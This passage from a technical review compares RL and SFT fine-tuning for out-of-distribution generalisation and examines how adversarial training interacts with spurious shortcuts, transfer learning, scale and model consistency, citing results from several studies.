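*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment but tested the model throughout SFT. In the card game, the Llama model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept improving.

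Starting RL from later checkpoints recovered some of the lost accuracy but rarely took it above the earlier peak. RL helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model got roughly 40% to 80% of the training puzzles right. Jin and colleagues say this is because RL needs a mixture of right and wrong answers.

They found a similar pattern when they trained models with a standard maths pipeline and tested them on six benchmarks outside maths. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.3% at its best SFT checkpoint, 51.1% at the end of SFT and 54.6% after RL. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 46.4%, 42.0% and 43.6%. RL therefore reversed about 85% of the drop from the best SFT checkpoint in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one.

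The comparison favours SFT somewhat, because its best checkpoint was picked using the out-of-distribution scores. "Recovery" also describes the average better than it describes each ability, because results differed between benchmarks. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the early checkpoint by more than four points on each of two broad knowledge tests, but it still scored nine points lower on following instructions.

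A developer could not have used the usual validation loss to find the best checkpoint, because the loss was still falling after out-of-distribution accuracy had begun to drop. With BERT on HANS, the validation score had the opposite problem and levelled off too early. Choosing when to stop therefore requires some out-of-distribution data.

### Instructions that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked why SFT models fail under a new rule. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The test prompts used new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

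A Qwen model trained on answers alone solved 98% of the usual puzzles but none of those whose instructions gave new names. When Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that had never changed during training.

To fix this, they varied the instructions during training, for example by naming the four moves with random words. They also tried SFT on worked solutions, which include the reasoning before the answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates, averaged where a column covers several tests.

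| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Face cards worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 39% | 24% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 88% | 32% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 100% | 58% | 46% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT on worked solutions, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 57% | 93% | 89% |
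| RL | 90% | 67% | 27% | 84% | 80% |

Varied instructions almost solved the problem of renamed moves. But on the card values that Chu and colleagues had tested, varied instructions raised accuracy only from 6% to 7%. That test changes the rule and also introduces numbers above 10, which the model never had to use in training. Worked solutions did raise accuracy substantially on that test, so fixed instructions explain only part of the original failure.

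The table has no RL run with varied instructions, so its fairest comparison is between RL and SFT on worked solutions, both with fixed instructions. RL did better on renamed moves, and SFT did better on harder puzzles and changed card values. However, Lin and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these tests, so all the results are probably better than they would be in practice. The worked solutions also came from a model they had first trained with RL on the same task.

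### Matching the amount of data

RL usually trains on many more answers than SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths. RL used eight answers per question and raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. The table shows the scores after SFT with one correct answer per question, and with as many answers as RL used.

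| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL with the larger datasets. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error of the difference, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On a second base model, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

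The larger dataset had about 138,000 answers, of which some 98,600 reached the wrong result. Adding these wrong answers improved scores outside maths, perhaps because many contained correct intermediate steps. Extra compute does not fully explain the improvement, because three passes through the 39,600 correct answers took about as much compute as one pass through the full set but gave lower scores outside maths.

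Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more rare solution methods. When they removed training answers that used rare methods, the model used those methods less often on two general benchmarks and got fewer questions right with them. This supports the link between training data and method use, but they did not report how much the removal lowered overall accuracy.

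The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B stayed seven points behind RL even with the larger dataset. The result shows that SFT can transfer gains already achieved through RL, but it gives little support for skipping RL.

Part of the gap may also come from answer format. The SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably didn't recognise the format of the model's answers. Without MMLU-Pro and a closely related test, RL's lead over this model falls from 8.9 points to 3.0.

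RL also selects its data automatically, since under GRPO a question has no effect if the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this focus on questions of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because SFT generalised better when they left out questions that the model had never solved during RL.

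### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that RL does less damage because it trains on the model's own answers. To measure how far training moves the model's outputs, they use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If RL removes the wrong answers and leaves the proportions of the others alone, the model ends with A at 80% and B at 20%. SFT on a dataset that always uses B ends with B at 100%. Both models are always right, but their divergences from the starting model $\pi_0$ differ:

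$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln 2\approx 0.69, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln 10\approx 2.30.$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect model with the smallest such divergence. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the researchers also tested the idea in experiments.

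The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When RL and SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. On the science task, the researchers also compared four training objectives. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, although only one of them also learned from wrong answers. The other amounts to SFT on correct answers that the current model has just written.

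The most direct test used a small image network whose old task was to recognise clothing. Its new task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of the old one with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were built to stay as close as possible to the image network's original predictions.

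These experiments measure the loss of old skills, not the ability to apply a trained skill under a new rule. Staying close to the original model can explain why RL avoids that loss, but not how RL raised accuracy with the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%. Staying close can also hinder learning. When Lin and colleagues penalised changes to a Llama model's weights, its success on renamed moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, but its success on the usual puzzles fell from 92% to 77%.

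In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that RL mainly improves how well a model decides when to keep an answer and when to try again. Their arithmetic experiments support this view, which would also help explain why RL's advantage in the card game grew with the number of attempts.

### Objective, data and stopping point

Each comparison controls some of the possible causes and leaves others open.

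| Comparison | Training data | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers for SFT, the model's own attempts with feedback for RL | Equal compute |
| Jin and colleagues | Different for SFT and RL | Many SFT checkpoints, with RL started from each |
| Lin and colleagues | Several SFT datasets, but no varied instructions for RL | Best checkpoint for each method, chosen on the shifted tests |
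| Hou and colleagues | Same questions and number of answers | Similar training compute, but one pass of SFT and no search over checkpoints |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, small network | SFT on answers from the RL-trained network | Many settings for SFT |

Only the last comparison comes close to controlling all three. In that comparison, SFT matched the RL-trained network on both the old and the new task, so the objective made no measurable difference once the answers were the same. But the network had only three layers, and the test measured forgetting.

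None of the language-model comparisons controls all three. A fair test would give both methods the same varied instructions and the same number of answers, then choose every checkpoint on one set of shifted data and score it on another. It should also include SFT on only the correct answers from the *untrained* model, to show how much SFT can achieve without answers from an RL-trained model.

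## Does one kind of robustness bring another, and does scale help?

No single intervention has fixed all three failures. Adversarial training protects image models against small alterations, but it can make them rely more on misleading backgrounds. It can also produce features that work better on new tasks, but this is not the same as robustness to shortcuts or distribution shift. The best new models are very accurate on simple questions but less consistent than one would expect from their scores. Larger models are not reliably more robust.

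### How adversarial training can strengthen a shortcut

A model trained to resist attacks might be expected to ignore misleading cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that the opposite can happen. They analyse a linear model with weights $\theta$. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can move its prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and always chooses the direction that makes the error larger. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under attack is

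$$L = \sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack. The value of $q$ depends on the attacker's limit. It is 2 for an $\ell_2$ limit, 1 for $\ell_\infty$, and infinity for $\ell_1$, which limits the total of all the changes. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm, even if they fit the data slightly less well.

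Suppose the correct output is $y = x_1$, where $x_1$ is the core feature, and a spurious feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data. A model with weights $(1, 0)$, which uses only $x_1$, fits this data perfectly, and so does a model with weights $(½, ½)$, which uses both features equally. The table shows how far an attacker can move each model's prediction.

| Attacker's limit | Core feature only | Equal split |
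|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.50\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the features, so splitting the weights weakens the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full $\varepsilon$, so splitting the weights doesn't help. But if $x_2$ is always three times as large as $x_1$, a model can fit the data with a weight of ⅓ on $x_2$ alone, and the attacker can then move its prediction by only $\varepsilon/3$.

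The model that splits its weight equally between the two features does worse when the correlation no longer holds. For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, it predicts 0, while the model that uses only the core feature still predicts 1.

This can happen even when the spurious feature matches the core feature imperfectly. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the equal split makes some errors even without an attack. But by the formula, it has a lower loss than the core feature alone under an $\ell_2$ attack once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.66.

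### Tests on image models

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with $\ell_2$ attacks and half with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. For Waterbirds, they trained a new last layer on the frozen features and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The table shows how many models had a larger gap than ordinary networks.

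| Test | $\ell_2$-trained models | $\ell_\infty$-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The effect is clear for $\ell_2$ training and doubtful for $\ell_\infty$ training, in line with the theory. In one of the larger cases, a ResNet-50 trained with $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

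The theory may not be the whole explanation. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which they seldom are in a photograph. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so these models may be worse at recognising birds. That alone could make them rely on the background, as in the earlier example with two cues.

Moayeri and colleagues also measured the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, which was lower for adversarially trained models. The same ratio for ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions but leaves the link between object and background intact, stayed roughly constant. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence, because a less accurate model can have a lower ratio without any loss of effective robustness. On the invented line used earlier to explain that measure, a model with 92% accuracy keeps 89% of it under distribution shift,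 while a model with 85% keeps 83%. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so their backgrounds may not explain all of the difference.

A shortcut can improve robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures from five classes were slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The stronger this correlation was, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain without an attack. A rise in robust accuracy on in-distribution data therefore does not show that a model relies less on shortcuts.

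### When perturbations reduce reliance on a shortcut

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out when the trade-off should hold. The data have one core and one spurious feature, each forming two bell-shaped clusters. The authors vary how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how far apart the clusters are, which determines how easy each feature is to learn.

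Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change at every step, so they study a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Shift every training example in the direction that most reduces this classifier's confidence in the correct answer.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature is no help.

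Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, they found no consistent improvement. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the second classifier was less accurate on balanced data if the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn. It could be more accurate if the correlation was only moderate or if the core feature was easier to learn.

As a simplified calculation, let a feature's signal be its average value after multiplying by the label, which is +1 or −1. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers the signals of an easier and a harder feature by the same amount, so the weaker signal loses a larger share. In these invented cases, the easier feature has cluster centres at ±2, the harder one at ±1, and the perturbation is 0.5.

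| Spurious feature | Core signal | Spurious signal | Spurious signal divided by core signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, agrees with 95% of labels | 1.0 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Easier, agrees with 70% of labels | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| Harder, agrees with 95% of labels | 2.0 → 1.5 | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.45 → 0.27 |

The perturbation strengthens the shortcut only in the first case. That case is also the most worrying in practice, because strong, easy cues lead models to learn shortcuts under standard training.

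The evidence for this theory comes entirely from synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced their simplified procedure with ordinary adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers. Their theoretical comparison used a perturbation of only 0.01, with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real images, so developers cannot yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help.

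### Adversarially trained models on new tasks

The best evidence for a benefit beyond security comes from transfer learning. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models to 12 image classification tasks. The table shows their accuracy on unaltered images.

| Task | Linear probing, ordinary → adversarially trained | Full fine-tuning, ordinary → adversarially trained |
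|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.7% → 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |
| Aircraft types | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% → 92.1% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% → 73.6% | 86.6% → 87.3% |

The adversarially trained models did better on average even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. But with linear probing, more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average gain was only 0.8 points, or 0.5 without CIFAR.

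Low image resolution seems to explain why CIFAR is different. Salman and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet's size, which spreads every detail over many pixels and makes small perturbations harder to hide. Models trained against fairly large perturbations transferred best to CIFAR, while the best perturbation limit for most other tasks was about a tenth as large. When they shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the other tasks behaved much like CIFAR. A developer therefore has to choose the strength of adversarial pretraining for each task.

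Francisco Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions about transfer in a separate 2020 study. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that models built on a robust ImageNet network were considerably more accurate on clean images than robust models trained from scratch, but less robust. With very few training images per class, the transferred models were both more accurate and more robust.

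*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that a pretrained model's vulnerability to attacks on ImageNet strongly predicted its vulnerability on new tasks after linear probing. For example, attacks designed for each image reduced the performance of one model, MoCo-v3, by 54% on ImageNet and 56% after linear probing.

These results are consistent with those of Moayeri and colleagues, because Salman and colleagues measured accuracy on new data from each task's own source, where a background cue still predicts the label. Adversarial training favours features that survive small alterations, which can include both an object's overall shape and the forest behind it. Better transfer accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model will stay accurate when the background changes.

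### Distribution shift and attacks during fine-tuning

In experiments by Li and colleagues, robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift changed differently during fine-tuning, which suggests that they don't have the same cause. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack fell sharply while clean accuracy stayed high. On DomainNet, accuracy on unfamiliar image styles rose with in-distribution accuracy, then levelled off at a lower value. Both declined slightly late in training, which Li and colleagues attribute to ordinary overfitting.

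They conclude that the two kinds of robustness have different causes and that developers should consider them separately. The advice is sensible, but they ran the attacks on five datasets and the distribution-shift tests on a sixth, DomainNet. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the datasets, especially since accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable on CIFAR-10. Attacking the DomainNet models as well would have settled this.

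The pattern on DomainNet is not universal either, since Jin and colleagues saw the two kinds of accuracy diverge when they fine-tuned language models.

Li and colleagues' scores by training style also don't show which style makes the best training data, because each model was tested on the styles it had not trained on. Models fine-tuned on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, while those fine-tuned on infographics averaged 73% and those fine-tuned on quick drawings 72%. The photograph models' tests included quick drawings, while the other two groups' tests included photographs, which resemble the pretraining data.

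Similarly, keeping a fine-tuned model close to the pretrained model often helps under distribution shift but can make attacks built on the public base model more effective.

### Do larger or newer models outgrow the problem?

Scale alone does not reliably improve robustness. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models did not consistently resist adversarial text better, and in ImageNet-RIB the models with the largest pretraining sets lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning. Scale can help when combined with the right training. When Salman and colleagues widened networks, transfer accuracy kept rising for adversarially trained ones but levelled off or fell for ordinary ones.

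Newer general-purpose models make few mistakes on simple questions, but they do not answer them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success was enough, so they could solve these problems but did not always do so.

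Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Random variation between tries could therefore produce much of the gap, so the lower score doesn't show that particular rewordings confuse the models. Users who need a system to be right every time can still use that score as a guide to what to expect.

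Stronger models are much more consistent than weaker ones. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although all scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols.

The exam overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. With only 136 families, a strict score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

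The exam provides little information about fine-tuning for a specific task. It tests general-purpose models without comparing them before and after such fine-tuning. Nobody knows which cues in the models' training data the questions preserve or break, and no attacker chooses the variants. A model could score 100% and still learn to rely on backgrounds when a developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand bird photographs. Running the exam on one model before and after that kind of fine-tuning would show whether the new training makes the model less consistent, but testing for the shortcut would still require images of birds on the wrong backgrounds.
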